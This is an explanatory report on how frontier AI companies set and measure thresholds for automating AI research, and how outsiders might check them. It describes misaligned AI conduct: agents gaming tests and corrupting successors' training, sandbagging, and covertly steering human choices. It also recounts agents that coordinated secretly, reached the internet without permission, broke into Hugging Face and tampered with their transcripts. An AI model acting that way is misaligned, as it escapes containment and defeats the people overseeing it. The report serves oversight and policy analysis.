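# How AI companies manage the risks of automating AI research, and how outsiders can check

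## What AI research automation is and why companies have written rules for it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now give much of this work to agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, running code and using other software, while a person checks in occasionally. The most extreme form of this automation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement. No company has reached that point, but Anthropic and OpenAI are moving toward it while warning that it could go badly wrong. Since 2023, a dozen companies have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous.

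### The steps of AI research, and who does them

Suppose a researcher suspects that the next model would reason better if its training data contained fewer low-quality web pages. Somebody must decide that the idea deserves computing time, design a test, write the code that filters the data, train a small model on the filtered data and watch that run for crashes. Then somebody must compare the small model with one trained on the unfiltered data, and persuade colleagues to use the filter in the main training run, which can take three months or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI to sort such work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

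Agents have automated building more than any other part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November the share had passed 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which cites the company's disclosures. Agents also make training material. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, describes a company employee who had used AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models.

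How well AI runs experiments depends heavily on how clearly the task is defined. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. OpenAI's November results, which cover requests from its own researchers, are more uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a finished model. They finished just under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

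The evidence on design and analysis is narrower. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and had its models propose a next step for each. A judge model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments where the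 researcher's choice could have been better, the figure is more useful for comparing models with one another than for comparing them with staff.

OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also says that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

Both companies have also tried to measure how much AI contributes to their research overall. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs. Pistillo and colleagues quote figures showing that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved.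 Anthropic found no part of the work it measured in which Claude operates fully autonomously. OpenAI compares the total running time of agents in its research organisation with total human labour. Agent time was lower until June 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure had reached 5.7 by November.

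An agent workday measures running time and is a weak measure of results. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether any of this has made AI progress faster, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

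### Could the process feed on itself?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines where the trend could lead. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

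Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Companies now employ thousands of researchers. If models reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of researchers with its computing power.

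Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, which works against the loop. The balance depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times the effective workforce doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent so far. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though they say these rest on limited data and simplified models. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

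It is a big assumption that nothing else would get in the way. Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas. The limited available data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if convincing experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has settled whether they do. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Models can practise on problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and coding, but in biology they may need slow and expensive feedback from laboratories. A three-month training run also limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another, unless companies find ways to improve a single model repeatedly.

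Tasks that agents cannot do also limit the speedup. If people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, and each step has to wait for the one before, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the agents are. The share of work left to people therefore matters a great deal to both sides. Anthropic concedes that more data and computing power might not produce research judgement, in which case progress could stall until somebody has a new idea, though it thinks this is unlikely.

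Specialists disagree about where automating AI research will lead. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. The camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the disagreement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also found researchers divided on the risks and timelines of these developments, and on whether they are possible at all. The case for preparing does not depend on the optimistic value of *r*, because several of the harms below require only that agents do more of the work and people see less of it.

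### How the harm could come about

Speed is the simplest route to greater risk. If agents shorten the interval between model generations, testers have less time to find a dangerous ability in each new model, and defenders have less time to prepare for it. How much this matters depends on the field. In computer security, AI may speed up defence as much as attack. In biology it probably will not. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

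Less human involvement can also cause harm in a different way. Suppose the agent writing the data filter described earlier has a flaw its developers have missed, such as a habit of gaming its tests. It keeps training examples that encourage the habit, so the next model learns it. That model is more capable and hides the habit better, and it then filters the data for the model after that. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. A system is "misaligned" when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. An agent could also corrupt the tests that would have exposed its successor's flaws.

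Human review is supposed to break this cycle, but it covers little of what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Requiring a person's approval may not help much either if that person relies on the agent's advice. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour an option chose that option 86% of the time.

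Part of this chain has already happened. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, as Chan and colleagues recount. The incident is good evidence that agents inside a company can escape containment and act together, but not that one model has passed a flaw to the next.

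A third worry is that someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Once the model is a competent researcher, the thief can also use copies of it to build a successor, and can drop the original company's monitoring. The more of its research a company automates, the more a theft would speed up the thief's research. Computing power limits this too, because a thief without large data centres can run only a few copies. A 2026 report on automated AI research by IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies develop and prototype security guidelines for protecting weights.

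Finally, companies often use their best models before anyone else can. If those models speed up research, the gap between the company's models and those available to the public may grow. Toner and colleagues note that outsiders would then find it harder to help manage the risks. IFP adds that the company could gain a large economic advantage, or a narrower one in hacking or persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative. The stakes are higher between states. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might act first.

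### What a framework is

The companies accept much of this reasoning. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But every human check takes time. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, according to a company figure in Pistillo and colleagues. A company that removes the wait gains on its competitors, which is a good reason to settle the rules before the pressure to do so is at its worst.

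A *framework* is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Suppose the company with the data filter writes one. It begins with a *threshold*, a level of capability or effect at which the framework calls for a stated response. The company might set the threshold at an agent that can carry a data-filtering project from idea to finished training set without help. Using that agent on the company's own data is *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, including before any public release. A policy that applied only to public release would not cover this use.

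If tests show that the agent has crossed the threshold, the framework calls for *safeguards*, technical or organisational measures meant to reduce a risk. A second model might read everything the agent does, an engineer might inspect a sample of the pages it discards, and the company might deny the agent access to the tests for the next model. Some risk remains, called the *residual risk*, because the second model may share the agent's blind spots and the engineer sees only a sample. Somebody has to judge whether that risk is low enough.

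A company can set out the grounds for that judgement in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Here the company would claim that the agent cannot seriously corrupt the next model. It might support the claim by planting a hundred faulty filters and counting how many its reviewers catch. Catching only 60 would undermine the argument, and even catching 99 would not settle it, because the planted faults may not resemble the ones a capable agent would hide. The case also covers only the stated use, so the company would need a new argument before putting an agent judged acceptably safe for writing filters in charge of the main training run.

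The idea of such policies dates from 2023. That September METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Each developer would state what level of capability it could handle with its current protections, and at what point it would stop deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, with METR's help. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

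Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds. By METR's count in 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Most first addressed the danger of outsiders misusing a model, for instance to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and only some treated the automation of AI research as a separate risk.

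## Where each company sets its thresholds

A company whose AI progress had sped up by 80% would almost certainly meet OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research automation, would probably meet one of Google DeepMind's, and would fall just short of Anthropic's threshold for acceleration. The three companies worry about the same process, but they measure different things against different baselines, and Google DeepMind gives no number.

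The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026 alone. The one in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is version 3.4 and took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out on April 17. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three: version 2 dates from April 2025. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, the company promised to revise it. OpenAI nevertheless kept the same levels in November for OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.)

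### Thresholds on the speed of progress

The obvious way to check whether AI research is speeding up too much is to measure its speed. The *acceleration factor* is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. At a factor of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

Anthropic sets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the rate at which the overall capabilities of AI models improve. The doubling would count only if automated research plausibly explained a substantial part of it and the trend seemed likely to lead to still faster progress.

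Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its training methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At twice the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity, which is an input to research, does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

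Anthropic has reworded this test twice since February. In version 3.0, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of changes that this could mean either faster growth in capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, version 3.1 specified growth in capabilities. It also replaced the fixed historical period with a new baseline, the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. Version 3.4 keeps that comparison and adds that progress must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

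The second comparison can change whether a company meets the test. Suppose progress ran at 10 units a year before agents did much of the work. Good training data then began to run out, and the rate would by now have fallen to 5 without agents, but with them it is still 10. The company could meet the test in version 3.1, because progress is twice as fast as it would be without agents, but not the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before.

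Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that progress may well stay level instead of accelerating if other causes keep slowing research as fast as AI speeds it up. That is fair, but the slowdown might end, for example if someone finds a new source of data, and progress would then jump with agents already doing much of the work. The revision also makes the test strictly harder to meet, since any case that satisfies the July wording would have satisfied April's. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

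One feature works in the other direction. The test covers a doubling that Anthropic observes *or expects*, so a convincing forecast is enough.

OpenAI's upper threshold, called Critical, has two alternative tests, one of which is a fivefold speedup in AI progress. A model meets this test if it brings about a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. It calls this test a lagging indicator because the test registers the speedup only after it has happened.

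Google DeepMind's threshold is "ML R&D acceleration level 1", where ML stands for machine learning. A model reaches this level if the company has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google DeepMind does not say which years count as historical, how much acceleration is substantial, or how long it must last, so the company can act early or wait.

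### Thresholds on what models can do

The frameworks also describe what a model would have to be able to do, which in principle allows a warning before progress speeds up.

The lowest of these thresholds is OpenAI's High. A model meets it if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. With such an assistant, a researcher who used to write all the code for an experiment could describe the experiment and get back working code and results, but would still decide what to try.

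By the time it reaches its High threshold, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, says the High threshold is low enough because models below it "aren't scary in this category".

In November, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold, the first of its publicly released models to do so, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra meets the threshold. Ten weeks before that judgment, OpenAI had announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern was a research goal and has no formal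 role in the framework, though it sounds much like a threshold.

The highest thresholds are for full automation. OpenAI's other test for Critical, its leading indicator, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a term the framework does not explain further. Anthropic asks whether its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Google DeepMind's "automation level 1" is reached when a model can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost.

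The differences in wording could affect which threshold AI reaches first. Suppose the researchers cost $100 million a year. Anthropic would count AI that did their work for up to $500 million, while Google DeepMind would count only AI that did it for around $100 million, so AI would meet Anthropic's cost test first. The comparison on scope depends on what "any team" means in Google DeepMind's threshold. If it means every team, the two tests are close. If one fully automated team is enough, AI would meet Google DeepMind's test much sooner.

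Anthropic once had a lower threshold as well. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it split this in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper one was dramatic acceleration. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the scheme.

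The current policy sets a single threshold for automated research and no early warning threshold below it, though it says that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible. The timing is a little awkward, because the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was dropped just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it. But Anthropic's main concern at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by its own models, which the current policy covers separately.

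Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels as an early warning for models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds can be based on test results, expert judgement and other information, but the framework does not specify the ones for research automation.

OpenAI's first framework had a category called Model Autonomy, which combined self-improvement with a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Version 2 made self-improvement a separate category because OpenAI thought it posed a distinct risk of rapid acceleration that would be hard to track.

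### Thresholds on sabotage

A model can corrupt its successor's training even when research is moving at its usual pace, and a threshold based on research speed would miss this. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore have thresholds for models that could work against the people overseeing them.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. Stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a *tracked* level, a category Google introduced in version 3.1 for harms that are significant but less than severe. The levels for acceleration and automation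 are *critical* levels, which are for severe harm.

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by a model's abilities alone, while Anthropic's depends as much on how people use the model. Anthropic's threshold applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold when the company gives it access to the training code, even if its abilities haven't changed.

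OpenAI has no such threshold. It lists "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category, meaning a risk it studies but has not set levels for. Another research category is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use.

### Who decides, and which companies have no threshold

The thresholds leave much open to interpretation, so it matters who interprets them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment and then inform the board. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" and names no office.

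None of the three companies lets an outsider make the decision. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, found that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported external tests of the model's biological and cyber capabilities and its tendency to sandbag, but none of self-improvement.

Other large developers have said less. In the frameworks they published in 2025, Amazon set a threshold at AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models, while Microsoft tracked AI research as part of a broader category of advanced autonomy. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but had no threshold for research automation. xAI's framework had none either, though it did address loss of control.

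### One company against every threshold

Some years later, the company with the data filter is making AI progress at 1.8 times its old rate. Agents write nearly all of its code, and people choose the experiments. The table applies each of the definitions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to this company.

| Threshold | What it takes | Does this company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Impact of a strong engineering assistant for every researcher, against 2024 | Almost certainly |
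| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | No, as far as anyone can tell |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Five times the 2024 speed for several months | No |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Twice the expected rate and twice the fastest past rate, observed or expected | Not yet |
| Anthropic, full substitution | Models able to replace all research staff within five times the cost | Probably not |
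| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Heavy reliance, wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Probably, but the company could argue |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Full automation of any research team at comparable cost | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, stealth and situational awareness | Enough of both that loss of control cannot be ruled out | Unknown without tests |

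Amazon's threshold would not apply either, since the company still needs its researchers, and Meta's and xAI's frameworks had nothing to apply.

The "not yet" result for Anthropic's acceleration test is a narrow one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a factor of 1.8 brings about a 52-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at Anthropic's threshold of 2. The result also depends on what would have happened without AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed by a fifth, agents have multiplied it by 1.8 ÷ 0.8, or 2.25, which is enough for version 3.1's comparison but not for version 3.4's. The policy also requires only an expectation of reaching the threshold, and if the factor was 1.4 a year ago, the company might reasonably expect it to reach 2 within the next year.

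The answers on full automation are also less certain than they look. Anthropic asks what its models *would be able to* do. Its staff may choose the experiments because the models are bad at choosing them, or because the company prefers to work that way. In the second case, the models might already meet the test for full substitution, and nobody would know without letting them try.

The company could cross the remaining speed thresholds by handing more of its work to agents, even if the agents got no better. Suppose a project used to take 18 days. People still do half of it at the old speed, which takes 9 days, and agents do the other half nine times as fast, which takes 1 day. The project now takes 10 days, a speedup of 1.8 times. If people kept 44% of the work instead of half, the project would take about 9 days and the speedup would reach Anthropic's threshold of 2. If they kept only a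 tenth, it would take 3.6 days and the speedup would reach OpenAI's threshold of 5.

This assumes that each step waits for the one before, that progress increases as fast as the work does, and that computing power never runs short. The last assumption is unlikely to hold all the way to 5. Still, the company could cross a threshold through a management decision about who does what, without a new model to test.

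### Does OpenAI's Critical threshold come too late?

The May critique argues that far too much will already have happened by the time OpenAI's lagging indicator registers anything. The arithmetic mostly supports this. At five times the 2024 speed, three months produce 15 months' worth of progress, and six months produce two and a half years' worth. The critique takes "several months" to mean six and gives a figure of roughly three years, about half a year more than its own assumptions imply. If each generation takes four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, six months is long enough for six successive generations of models.

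Both figures leave out the progress made while the company is speeding up. For simplicity, the critique assumes that a company jumps from normal speed straight to five times that speed. If the factor instead climbed steadily from 1 to 5 over a year and then stayed there, the company would make three years' worth of progress during the climb and another two and a half during the six months at full speed. It would meet the lagging indicator after 18 months, when the field had moved forward by five and a half years.

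On the same path, the factor passes 2 after three months, but Anthropic could not be sure of that straight away. If it needed another six months of evidence, it would reach its threshold after nine months, by which time there would have been slightly less than two years' worth of progress. The lower number therefore brings the threshold forward by nine months on the calendar and by about three and a half years' worth of progress.

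OpenAI's best reply is that a model needs to meet only one of the two indicators, and the leading one should come first. If OpenAI built an agent that does research better than the best humans and tested it before putting it to work, the leading indicator would apply before that agent had begun to accelerate research. The critique is therefore too quick to conclude that "we can basically ignore" this indicator because such an agent is no early warning.

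But that order isn't guaranteed. In the calculation above, the company reached a factor of 5 with people still doing a tenth of the work, and that tenth could well include choosing the experiments. Its agents were fast and competent, but not necessarily superhuman scientists. A company could therefore reach five times the old speed without first meeting the leading indicator, and would then have to wait the several months that the lagging indicator requires.

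It is also hard to say what would count as a superhuman research scientist, because the framework sets no test. OpenAI plans to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That system might be only as good as a decent member of staff but available in very large numbers, in which case OpenAI could meet its goal and maintain that the leading indicator did not apply.

The critique could have given High more attention, but High does not fill the gap. OpenAI has already crossed High, and its framework has no threshold between High and Critical, where it calls for a halt to further development until adequate safeguards are specified. The invented company is in this gap and would stay there as its factor rose from 1.8 to 3 and then to 4.

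The critique's third complaint is that nobody could measure the lagging indicator. The framework does not define a generational improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. The omission is awkward because OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a category include being able to measure the capability.

The critique goes further and suggests that a fivefold acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty". The figure it cites does not support this. Epoch AI's estimate of how long training methods take to double in efficiency has a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold speed-up would shrink that range to 0.9 to 2.9 months, which does not overlap with the old one. A twofold speed-up would shrink it to about 2.3 to 7.2 months, which does. On this evidence, imprecision is a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold than for OpenAI's fivefold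 one, because a larger speed-up is harder to mistake for noise. An estimate based on only a few months of data would have a much wider range, though, and the critique is right that gains from the later stages of training are even harder to measure.

Its proposed replacement is a threshold based on ability. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The critique would have companies halt when an independent body found a horizon of two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading AI conference. The critique describes two months as somewhat arbitrary. Still, the proposal has a specific number and a check by someone outside the company, which is more than OpenAI's leading indicator offers. But it does not establish how closely a model's time horizon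 is linked to how much the model speeds up a company's research.

### Effects or abilities

There is a good case for measuring effects. Much of the danger comes from speed, and test scores can rise for a long time without any clear change in speed. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, but outsiders still cannot tell how much faster progress has become. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into a company's way of working than from any one model, so a test of a single model could miss it. A measure of effects would also be harder for a sandbagging model to defeat, provided the model did its best work outside the tests.

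Google DeepMind also points out that effects are easier to observe in AI research than in other fields, because the company is the most determined user of its own model and can look at its own progress. In contrast, a company cannot watch a terrorist group use its model, and must assume that others may try harder than its own testers did to draw out a dangerous ability.

Effects, however, appear late and have several causes at once. A company that doubles its computing power will also speed up, so someone has to work out how much of the change is due to agents. Anthropic deals with the lateness by accepting a forecast, and with the mixed causes by asking only that automation *plausibly* explains much of the doubling in the pace of progress. Both choices are sensible, but they leave the company's own staff to judge whether the threshold has been met, when the company may have to slow down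 if it has. A Google DeepMind model reaches acceleration level 1 only if the company has already used it to speed up development, so advance warning has to come from the alert threshold, whose content the company has not published.

Ability tests are worth keeping mainly because a company can run them before it gives a model any work. To be useful that early, they have to be specific, and "superhuman research scientist" is too vague. Anthropic compared its models' suggestions with the choices its researchers had made at 129 difficult moments, which is closer to a usable leading indicator. With a fairer sample of moments and a pass mark chosen in advance, the invented company could use a similar test to find out whether its people choose the experiments because they are better at it than the model.

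## How companies measure the automation and acceleration of research

The invented company's factor of 1.8 was an assumption. A real company can't measure this factor directly, so it would have to estimate it from test scores, staff surveys, counts of merged code, records of who did which task, and bills for computing power. Any of these can show a large increase even if AI progress has not sped up.

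### Research benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The company gives a model the tasks and the software it needs to run code, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model completes. SWE-bench uses real bugs from open-source software, MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, RE-Bench compares models with human experts on research engineering, and PaperBench tests whether models can replicate published papers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for research automation and points out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. Few test whether a model can choose which ideas are worth trying.

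A good score can also overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, describe a check in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Averages can also mislead. A single score would have hidden that OpenAI's agents did well on training runs but poorly on inference.

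A model *saturates* a benchmark when it gets nearly everything right. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 90% and 97%. The third may improve on the second as much as the second did on the first, but the test has no harder tasks left to show it. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, finds that models now take only months to saturate tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

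Saturation is a serious problem for the frameworks because a low score is the easiest way to show that a model is below a threshold. A near-perfect score leaves the company without evidence either way, since the test is easier than the job and passing it does not show that the model is above the threshold. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a complaint that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation and that little else ruled out a dramatic acceleration.

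Some tests have no maximum score, such as Anthropic's task of speeding up a small model's training code and, at least until testers run out of long tasks, METR's time horizon. Neither score converts easily into a speed-up of research. METR (2026) warns that a model with twice the time horizon does not automate twice as much work. It may need half as many interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer. To convert either score, a company would have to know how long its researchers spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, which means collecting detailed logs or screen recordings.

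### Staff surveys

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. In March 2026, the median estimate was fourfold, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026).

These answers are hard to interpret. Someone who uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20 might report a 20-fold gain, even though nobody would have built the dashboard by hand and it adds little to the research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an outside body should ideally run such surveys, preferably questioning staff who understand exactly how one notion of speed-up differs from another.

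People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers did tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of this, and the tools have improved a lot since. But METR (2026) still saw reasons to doubt the self-reports in a survey it published in May. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

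Repeating the trial as a check has become difficult. METR (2026) found that more and more developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore misses many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Surveys probably overestimate how much AI helps, while trials now underestimate it, so there is a wide gap between their estimates.

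### Counts of code and shares of work

Anthropic measures coding output by dividing the amount of code merged each day by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. The figure was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

An increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in research, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. AI also makes it easy to write code that hardly matters. For roughly this reason, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

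The share of work that agents lead has a similar flaw, because it can rise without agents taking over any work from people. Suppose a company's staff complete 100 tasks a week, and agents then start leading 35 extra small tasks a week that nobody would otherwise have done. If the staff still complete their 100, the agents' share is 35 out of 135, or 26%, the same figure Anthropic reported for August. Yet the research may be barely faster. A comment on Redwood Research's blog points out that such shares don't account for how AI changes *what work* a company does.

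The share of research work done by agents can also understate how much the research has sped up. If agents take over one task that used to hold up everything else, the share hardly rises, but the research speeds up a great deal.

### Where the computing power goes

Companies track computing power closely because it is expensive. A company can break down its total use into training, experiments, testing, serving customers and running agents for its own staff. If the share used by internal agents grows relative to the share used to serve customers, automation is probably increasing. Companies already keep these records for other reasons, so the records are harder to distort by accident than survey answers.

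The percentages are difficult to interpret, though, when total computing power is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and says it is rising fourfold a year. If a company quadruples its computing power from 100 units to 400 while the share for internal agents falls from 10% to 5%, the agents' use still doubles, from 10 units to 20. More efficient models also complicate the measure, because they do the same amount of agent work with less computing power.

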